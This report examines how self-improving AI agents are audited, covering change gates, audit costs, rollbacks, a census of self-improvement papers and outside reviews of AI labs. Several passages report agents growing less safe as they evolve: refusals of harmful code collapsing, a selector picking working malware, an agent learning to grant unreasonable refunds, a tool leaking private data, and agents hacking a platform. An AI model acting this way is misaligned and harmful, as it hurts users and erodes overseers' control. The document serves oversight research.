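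In another experiment, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent organised its work on programming tasks. The best version made three independent attempts and chose one of them. Its refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and in one case it chose a working malicious program over a harmless imitation. Making three attempts does not look dangerous, so a reviewer might well have approved the change.

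Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When Shao and colleagues let models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten, the share of safe answers fell steadily. A customer-service agent that learned from its memory stayed stable for most of 60 rounds, and a safety audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The agent became much less safe shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

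Harmless experience can be enough to make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models collect notes from ordinary tasks on websites and in simulated households, without changing the models. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on three safety benchmarks. On a test with a web browser, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the agents kept learning as they worked, none returned to its original level of safety.

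A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with extra instructions of the same length in place of the notes. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browser requests with these instructions, compared with 51% when it had notes from continuing work. The content of the notes, which explained how to get things done but rarely when to stop, therefore caused most of the increase.

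But some of the increase reflects better skills rather than worse judgement. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which the notes turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the main cause was that the notes had corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, a formatting mistake had prevented the agent from carrying out the request. The agent still became more dangerous in these cases, but not because it had become less cautious.

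### Task success and safety in the same tests

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety together in a simulated personal assistant. The assistant could rewrite its operating rules, memory handling or tools while it did ordinary tasks. The researchers then stopped the changes and compared the assistant with an unchanged copy on new tasks that each had a safe solution.

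Across three models, the changed assistants completed 47.2% of the 720 final tests, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. The changed assistants also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, and the unchanged ones in none. A gate that counted only completed tasks would have scored the changed version higher overall.

The contrast between 43.9% and zero greatly exaggerates the usual effect. The researchers had searched for tests in which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one behaved safely, revising the tasks up to five times. Across all 3,435 attempts in the search, the changed assistants behaved unsafely in 32.2% and the unchanged ones in 24.3%. Only the changed assistant was unsafe in 514 attempts, and only the unchanged one in 242. Even these figures probably overstate the difference, because the search was designed to find it.

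The failures often came from shortcuts that were useful in their original setting. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked. This would be harmless in a task that needed the details, but the same tool could later send them to the wrong person. Tools led to unsafe behaviour in 55.8% of the final tests, changes to operating rules in 38.8%, and changes to memory in 37.1%.

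### Adding safety to the audit

Warnings in the prompt only partly restored refusals. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its stored strategies as suggestions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A similar warning raised the rate from 5.6% to 13.1% for the agent that chose between three attempts. It is therefore safer for the gate itself to test properties such as refusal.

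Averaging a safety score with the task score would be a poor test, because a large gain in one could hide a loss in the other. Wang and colleagues found the same problem even within single benchmarks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* avoids this by giving each protected ability its own test and limit. A coding agent that fixed more bugs would still fail if it refused far fewer harmful requests.

The gate also has to check that the agent has not started refusing harmless tasks. When Zhao and colleagues included notes about refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but also refused more ordinary ones. A gate that tested only whether agents refused harmful requests would have scored this change as an improvement.

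Separate tests can protect only the properties that someone thought to include. Das and colleagues tried a more general check, which reads an assistant's reasoning and blocks answers that seem risky. In tests with one model, it blocked 56 of 79 harmful answers and 11 of 113 safe ones. It blocked about 90% of harmful answers caused by changed rules or memory but only 55% of those caused by changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

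## What an audit costs and what a rollback restores

Longer time limits, comparisons with older versions, separate safety tests and fresh hidden tasks all make an audit more reliable, but the extra runs cost money. An audit can also slow progress by rejecting good changes. When it accepts a bad one, the damage depends on how quickly someone notices and how much a rollback can restore.

### Counting the trials

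SEAL's audit score is an average over all hidden instances and all repeats of each. The number of trials in a whole run is therefore

trials = instances × repeats × versions compared × rounds.

Suppose an audit has 20 hidden tasks, runs each three times for both the candidate and the incumbent, and does this for ten rounds. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 trials.

Guo and colleagues score the incumbent again in every round. If the auditor stores the incumbent's score instead, the audit takes 660 trials, with 60 for the starting version and 60 for each of the ten candidates. An accepted candidate needs no new trials because the score it passed with becomes the incumbent's score.

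Reusing the incumbent's stored score is safe if the tasks, the grader, the underlying model and the test conditions stay the same, and if the incumbent scores nearly the same each time it runs. If its scores vary between runs, the stored score partly reflects luck. A candidate that has just passed probably scored a little above its average, so its stored score sets the bar too high for later candidates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the gate checks the incumbent's scores for a trend, using only the rounds that re-ran it, and widens its margin of error if it finds one.

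For a fixed number of trials, more tasks are better than more repeats. With n tasks and m repeats, the variance of the average score is B/n + W/(n × m), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. With 60 trials, the second term is W/60 however the auditor divides them, but the first term falls from B/20 with 20 tasks to B/60 with 60 tasks. Wang and Qi measured how much an agent's results vary by chance and found that adding tasks made the measurement steadier, while adding runs per task did not. However, someone has to write the extra tasks and keep them secret.

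### What the trials cost

In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to work out what others know, one trial costs between $0.002 and $0.256 depending on the model, so 1,200 trials cost between $2.40 and $307. A task takes about 16 minutes on average. Running 1,200 trials of that length one after another would take 320 hours, though an auditor can run many at once.

Audits that use software repair tasks are more expensive. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one pass over its version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. At an assumed $500 a pass, ten audit rounds would cost $10,000 if each runs both the old and new versions of the system once, or $5,500 if the old version's scores are stored and reused. Detecting a one-point gain in the earlier REUSE example takes 41,000 tasks,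 so running both versions once on each task would cost $82,000 at $1 a trial.

An audit costs more when it has to protect several abilities. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks. At that rate, testing ten candidates and a starting version would cost about $8,800.

An audit can therefore cost more than the search it controls. Meng and colleagues gave each research agent $500 for training and running models, and paid for the final evaluation separately. When they doubled the agents' budget in four cases, three scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03, and one fell by 0.06. This is weak evidence because each case was run only once, but it suggests that moving some money from the search to the audit may slow progress only slightly.

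Auditors can save in several ways, each with its own risk.

- **Stop early**, as ZayxShawn's PACE does. In one experiment, it used 1,712 evaluations where the keep-if-higher rule used 2,080, a saving of about 18%.
- **Run each task once.** *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, does this and suggests that its predecessor did so because a run could cost thousands of dollars. The predecessor had more than 300 tasks, so luck on single tasks mostly averaged out. With 20 tasks it would not.
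- **Run only some of the tasks.** *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that this can save money while observing the wrong groups of tasks. A regression in a group that the auditor skipped would then go unnoticed.
- **Predict the result before the agent finishes**, as *EarlyEval* proposes. A predictor that learned from older agents might miss a new fault that appears only at the end of a task.

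### Writing, guarding and replacing hidden tasks

Generating a task by machine in *EnactToM* costs $0.74, but a task that passes all the checks costs $9.70, because the pipeline makes about 13 attempts for each one it keeps. The checks include formal verification and review by a judge. A set of 2,000 tasks that pass costs $19,400.

Tasks from real work need a lot of filtering, as the screening of SWE-bench showed. Machine-written tasks are cheaper, but if the model that writes them resembles the optimiser, both may miss the same situations.

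Guarding the tasks takes continuous work. The monitoring agent in RSIGym had to read every active run as it happened. The breach it caught involved only about $0.06 of model calls, but Meng and colleagues still had to exclude the whole run from their results.

How often the auditor replaces the tasks can matter more than the price of each task. Replacing all 20 after every ten rounds costs $194 at *EnactToM*'s price, while replacing them every round costs $1,940. The incumbent's stored score also can't be used with new tasks, so the auditor has to run the incumbent again. If the tasks change every round, the example again needs 1,200 trials.

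### Good changes that the gate rejects

Rejecting an improvement causes no visible fault, so the loss is easy to overlook. In the forest-cover experiment, Sun and colleagues' Bonferroni-style gate ended 4.7 points behind the rule that kept the best-scoring candidate when there were 2,000 hidden examples, but only 0.3 points behind when there were 10,000. So more hidden tasks can make up for much of what a strict rule loses, if the auditor can obtain them.

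Large improvements pass strict tests more easily. In ZayxShawn's experiments with one large improvement available, PACE found it at every error level from 1% to 10% and with 20 to 80 test problems. The stricter rule that also corrected for repeated testing missed it completely at the 1% level. With 20 problems, this rule gained 0.41 on average, compared with 0.58 for PACE.

Resubmitting a rejected change may not help. If the hidden tasks are fixed and the results hardly vary, a wrongly rejected change will be rejected every time. If the results do vary, resubmitting gives both good and bad changes another chance to pass.

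The agent also doesn't learn why the gate rejected its change. After a series of rejections, such as the 19 in the long SEAL run, it can't tell whether its ideas are poor, its changes narrowly missed the threshold, or the incumbent scored well in the audit by chance.

Detailed feedback can be much more useful than a plain "reject". In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 read the logs of an agent's failed attempts at Terminal-Bench and found three faults that a rejection alone would not have revealed. The agent stopped when its output was cut off, treated its own claims to have finished as true, and shut down background programs that the task needed. After Opus 5 fixed these faults, the success rate rose from 30.3% to 40.8%, and tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 15 to 26. Because Opus 5 had studied these tasks, the new score is a development score, and it overstates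 the gain if some of the fixes help only on those tasks.

The usual compromise, as in the forest-cover experiment, is to give the agent detailed feedback from development tasks but only a decision from the hidden ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that future gates could return rounded scores or summaries with added noise, if the error budget accounts for the information these reveal. An auditor could also reveal a few hidden tasks after a rejection and then replace them. Five replacements would cost about $49 at *EnactToM*'s price, though probably much more for realistic coding tasks.

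### The losses that a gate prevents

Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how much damage the loop does without a gate. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for SAGE and the keep-if-higher rule, averaged over their four language models.

| Benchmark | Solved tasks broken, keep if higher | Solved tasks broken, SAGE | Gain in final score with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 12.8 points |
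| LiveMath (mathematics) | 34.8% | 0% | 15.4 points |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 17.4% | 0% | 2.6 points |
| ALFWorld (simulated households) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8 points |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.0 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the risk of regressions. The first two rows fit this, but the other three do not. On SpreadsheetBench, SAGE prevented all the losses but gained only 2.6 points, while on SearchQA it prevented few and gained 6.0. Preventing losses therefore can't fully explain the higher scores.

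In the Breakout experiment with equal numbers of proposals, SEAL prevented nearly all of the drop from a run's best score and rejected 6.8 candidates per run. Guo and colleagues list the false-rejection rate as a measure but don't report it in the main text, so the number of improvements SEAL wrongly rejected is unknown.

In the forest-cover experiment with 2,000 examples, by contrast, the Bonferroni-style gate blocked far more improvement than the false promotions took away. A strict gate is worthwhile when bad changes destroy abilities that the loop is unlikely to recover.

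### What a rollback restores

Even a good gate will sometimes accept a bad change. Wang and Qi define *recoverability* as how easily a platform can undo such a change, and measure three things. The first is whether the undo needs a new approval. A platform that kept the old version can restore it without one. Otherwise, it has to write an undo, which must be approved by the same gate that accepted the bad change. *Restoration fidelity* is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change. The *blast radius* is the share whose outcome differed while the change was in use.

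They tested this with an agent that handles customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. The changes were edits to its prompt. An agent's results vary by chance, so they also reran the unchanged agent to see how often outcomes differed without an edit.

The researchers tested rollback from a stored copy by writing the old prompt back. They then simulated a lost copy by hiding the old prompt and asking the optimiser to write an edit meant to undo the change, which it did three times.

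| Method | Tasks | Same outcome as the original | Same outcome for the unchanged agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | 20 | 95% | 95% | none |
| Rewritten undo 1 | 30 | 75% | 98% | 23 points |
| Rewritten undo 2 | 30 | 83% | 98% | 15 points |
| Rewritten undo 3 | 30 | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The stored copy restored the agent's behaviour to within noise, as expected, because the prompt was identical. The rewritten undos fell short by an average of 16 points (95% interval 7 to 27).

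The three rewritten versions passed 52% to 57% of the training runs, compared with 62% for the original, but chance could explain the gap, so they may not be worse. The gate rejected all three, so none went into use. They were also close variants of one another, and Wang and Qi tested them on different tasks from those used for the stored copy. The experiment supports keeping old versions, which takes little storage for a prompt, but it provides little evidence about how well an undo could work in general.

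A stored copy is less useful if someone discovers the fault late. Suppose the coding agent accepts a bad change in round 3 and a good one in each of rounds 4 to 8. Returning to the version from round 2 removes the fault along with the five improvements. The auditor can try to add them back one by one, using 60 trials for each and 300 in total, but some may depend on the faulty code. The copy also has to include everything the agent can change. If the auditor restores the code but leaves the agent's notes, the agent may use them to reintroduce the fault.

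### What no rollback can repair

A rollback changes what the agent does next, but it can't take back a refund or an answer that a customer has already received. To estimate how far such effects reach, Wang and Qi put four accepted changes into use one at a time on 50 airline tasks. They lost some of the data for one change. The other three altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks, compared with 8% when they reran the unchanged agent. The average difference from that rerun was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 27.

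Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. The average pass rate barely moved, so an audit based only on the average would have shown almost no effect. The 17% measures how widely the changes affected outcomes rather than how much harm they did, since nearly half of the altered outcomes were improvements.

Suppose an airline handles 1,000 conversations a day and notices a bad change after three days. If 17% of outcomes change, as in the test, about 510 conversations are affected before the rollback. Giving the new version to only 5% of customers at first would reduce this to about 26, though the airline would have less evidence each day and might take longer to notice the problem.

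### When a change needs human approval

Wang and Qi propose a rule, which their platform applies, that a change may go live without human approval only if two conditions hold. The platform must have kept the old version, and it must have measured the verifier's agreement with a trusted reference (its "strength") and found it high enough. If either condition fails, the platform refuses the change and records which one failed, so that a person can see what is waiting.

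| Change | Old version | Verifier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tool definition or skill | kept | measured and strong enough | may go live automatically |
| Model weights | kept | a learned judge that may fail without warning | needs human approval |
| Model weights, with no saved copy | lost | any | needs human approval |

The argument for requiring both a strong verifier and a stored copy is that neither makes up for the other. Even a strong verifier makes rare mistakes, which could become permanent without a stored copy. If the verifier is weak, the loop would keep making and undoing useless changes even with a stored copy. The argument for the stored copy is more convincing than the one for the strong verifier, because the best-of-K rule did well in the forest-cover experiment despite its many false promotions.

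The experiments also support the condition on stored copies better than the one on verifier strength. Wang and Qi estimate that confirming the harm from weaker verifiers would take about 220 test tasks, eleven times as many as they had. They also give no general threshold for verifier strength. Choices began to get worse below a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs per candidate, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15, so each platform would have to find its own threshold.

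Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits end to end, and only in simulation. They did not test weight updates, so the rule's result for them follows from its definitions. They also exclude agents that deliberately work against the gate.

The rule also doesn't limit how much harm a change can do. A prompt edit that makes an agent grant too many refunds meets the first condition because the old prompt is easy to restore, but the money may be gone. Where an agent can take irreversible actions, a platform could also require human approval for those actions, or release each change to a small group of customers first.

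## Who audits self-improvement in research, laboratories and law

Researchers who build a self-improvement loop decide for themselves whether to add a separate verifier. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues completed a census of how often they do. The largest loops are probably at the AI companies, which use their current models to build the next ones. Outsiders see much less of that work, and the companies largely decide how much outsiders see.

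### What published studies check

The census covers papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Chen and colleagues found 173 papers, of which 114 ran a self-improvement loop and reported the results. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. A person also independently coded a random sample, which included 22 of the 90 studies.

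| What the study reports | All 90 studies | The 22 in the human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 60% | 45% |
| Audited results from at least two runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |

Of the 36 studies that don't meet the first standard, 14 also used their evaluation tasks to select something, such as which version to report. Five held out tasks for only part of the main result, eight don't explain how the tasks relate to the loop, and nine report no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

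The second row matters because a loop can succeed by chance. An audit on fresh tasks can show that the final system is better than the first, but not whether the same loop would succeed again. In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop once or don't say how often they ran it. Cost is one likely reason, since each run may train models or execute thousands of agent attempts.

Half of the studies (45) claim that gains build up over several rounds, and 27 of these audited more than one round. Over three rounds, a system called ECG-RSI cut its error rate on the tasks that guided the loop from 39.63% to 21.33%. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when its performance fell on three of them. An audit of the final version alone would have shown a large improvement, but not that the last round added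 almost nothing.

### The swap test

A stronger claim is that the system has become better at improving itself. Rising scores can't establish this, because some systems are easier to improve than others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, systems A and B both score zero, and any improver, good or bad, adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems far better, although the two are equally good.

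A *swap test* removes this confusion.

1. Make two copies of one starting system.
2. Let the earlier improver work on one copy and the later improver on the other, with the same budget.
3. Audit both resulting systems on the same held-out tasks.

MetaRSI, one of the systems in the census, ran this test. The original improver added 4.9 points to its copy and the updated one added 7.2. The result can depend on the underlying model. In STOP, an older system, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an improver that the system had discovered with one that people had designed, running each three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the paper reported as inconclusive.

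Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver. The table shows what they compared.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, budget not clearly equal | 3 |
| A run in which the improver could change and a run in which it was frozen | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Freezing the improver is a useful experiment because it shows whether allowing the improver to change led to better results over a whole run. But the runs with and without freezing soon arrive at different systems, so the experiment doesn't show which improver is better. In 22 of the 23 studies with any comparison, the proposed method performed better.

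The swap test can also detect a candidate that does its tasks slightly better but is worse at proposing changes. The gates described so far would accept such a candidate because they test only its own task performance. Earlier research cited in the census found that a self-modifying coding agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. Running a swap test every round would take a lot of compute, since each test reruns the loop from a common start, so an auditor could reserve it for changes to the improver itself.

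### How far to trust the counts

The person who coded the random sample of 30 papers did not see the AI assistant's proposed codes. The two disagreed on 177 of the 900 entries. A third reader settled each disagreement without knowing who had given which answer, and sided with the person 174 times and the assistant three times. The assistant was right on 81% of all entries.

Its errors tended to make the studies look better than they were. It initially credited 66% of the sampled papers with evaluating on tasks not used for selection, but the final figure was 41%. Chen and colleagues tightened the rules and recoded the other papers, again with AI assistance, but no person checked most of those entries. The true share among the 90 studies is therefore probably below 60%, though the sample is too small to give a precise figure. The low share of audited reruns is more reliable, because the human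 coding put it even lower.

The swap-test counts have better support. An independent coder classified all the relevant comparisons by type and agreed with the earlier coding in 81% of cases. Chen and colleagues adopted the independent coder's answers and then applied a stricter rule about identical starts, which removed two studies from that group.

The census records only what researchers reported, so a team that reran its loop but didn't report it is counted as not having rerun it. The search also misses papers that don't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". But 20 established works, most of them outside the search, show a similar pattern. Nearly all held out at least some tasks, and a quarter audited repeated runs.

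### Laboratories that measure themselves

A company that uses its models to develop their successors is an optimiser too, and it usually measures the results itself.

Anthropic published one such measurement in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the index's scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude did at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none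 was at AL5.

Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. Those models may share habits with the ones whose work they rate, which could cause the kind of grader bias described earlier. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The census suggests an inexpensive check, in which outside researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings. Even an accurate index would measure only who did the work, so it would still rise if Claude led more projects and did them badly.

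Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 of these agents were at work at any one time on its most-used platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It said the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. That rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through. To find out, someone has to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops.

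OpenAI's claim about its own research also rests on its own evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would make the evidence more systematic, including ones that track capital's share of research spending, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps pace.

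### What outsiders have checked

The best-documented outside checks come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Featured Research* lists reviews of several Anthropic risk reports, a test of the company's internal agent monitoring in March 2026, and an investigation into the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Companies gave METR access to and free use of their models, but METR does not accept payment for this work.

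For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR welcomed the process but warned that the practices used would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

An outside reviewer can also disagree with the company. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on the dangers of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey about the use of AI models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

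METR's largest review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), addressed that acceleration. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the review on 5 November. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the list of evidence METR could examine, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on efficiency and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

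METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

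The review revealed information missing from the company's own publications. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

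METR's estimate relies on the figure of 1.9 from Anthropic's own benchmark index, not on a hidden test like those in SEAL or REUSE, so a flaw in the index would affect the estimate too. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The work on METR's list consists of reviews, tests and investigations, none of which appears to have given METR a vote on whether Anthropic or OpenAI could adopt a new version of a model.

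### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. In it, he committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment.

Anthropic named its first partner six days later. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

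This access would address a weakness of reviews like METR's, which examine what the company has agreed to provide. An evaluator who sees training in progress might discover that the company ran a test five times and reported the best result. But Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report what they find.

Anthropic pays Accenture for now, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants long-term funding to come from governments or a shared fund. Anthropic also planned to add other evaluators and was discussing a pilot with METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for their own work.

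METR's November report came from work that began well before this commitment and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*, OpenAI has started to publish regular reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour, beginning with six in September. OpenAI writes these reports itself, though they may still be valuable.

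### Laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to document how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from internal uses of their models such as automated AI research. But neither law provides for an outsider to check whether a company follows its own plan, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out. Early drafts of both laws required audits, but legislators removed the provisions, which did not specify who would carry out the audits, what qualifications auditors needed or how they would stay financially independent.

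The essay gives an example of what happens without an auditor. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its published safety policy. The policy is ambiguous in places, and no trusted body existed to settle the argument, so it played out on social media.

Two other Californian bills concern the auditors themselves. A 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have accepted reports of misconduct. It would not have given auditors a veto over a model.

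At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may see | Can the auditor stop a release? |
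|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 review | Anthropic invited METR | sensitive internal data, with a few items withheld | no |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, which also pays | about as much as an employee | no such power announced |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | nobody, since they require no audit | not applicable | not applicable |
| SB 813, 2025 draft | the developer, from a list of approved bodies | what the approved body requires for certification | no, but it can withhold the certificate |
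| White House accord | presumably each company | no enforceable right of access | no enforceable power |

In a self-improvement loop with a gate like SEAL's, a failed audit keeps the candidate out of use. In all of these schemes, however, a company could release a model despite a bad result, though it would risk its reputation and, under the SB 813 draft, its legal protection.

### The case for outside auditors, and the objections

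Hyperdimensional's argument for auditors starts from the fact that investors trust a large company's published income mainly because a private auditor has checked it against common standards, under public oversight. The essay roughly estimates, using an AI tool, that the average audit fee is less than 0.10% of revenue. Its author discloses ties to several organisations in the field, including a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. METR's review supports the argument more directly, because it found that a company's public account had understated something important.

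The accounting comparison suggests that an auditor who depends on a company for fees may become lenient. Anthropic both chose Accenture and pays it. Shared or public funding would weaken this dependence, as would having several evaluators who can contradict one another. Hyperdimensional suggests that insurers could require verification before they cover a developer's liability. Insurers have reason to want a strict auditor, since they pay if something goes wrong. METR refuses fees, which removes one pressure, but it still can't work without the access that companies grant.

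Even an independent auditor may be unable to publish its evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on what was removed. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word, but they can't check its reasoning. A second auditor with the same access could check it without making anything more public.

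Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also an objection to auditing. McCandlish argues that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to keep some details out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to keep them from the auditor. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak or theft, but a company can reduce that risk by having evaluators work on its own secured systems, provided the company can't read the evaluators' hidden test tasks there.

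METR's review took 11 weeks. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it would have made about 22 weeks' worth of its former progress in that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that training runs for two unreleased models finished between August and October, while the review was under way. If every new model had to wait for a review like this, development would slow considerably, and small companies might struggle with the cost. Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait by following a model from the start of training, and automated tests could handle routine changes. No auditor in the table can make a company wait, so for now development continues during an audit and the public learns the results late.
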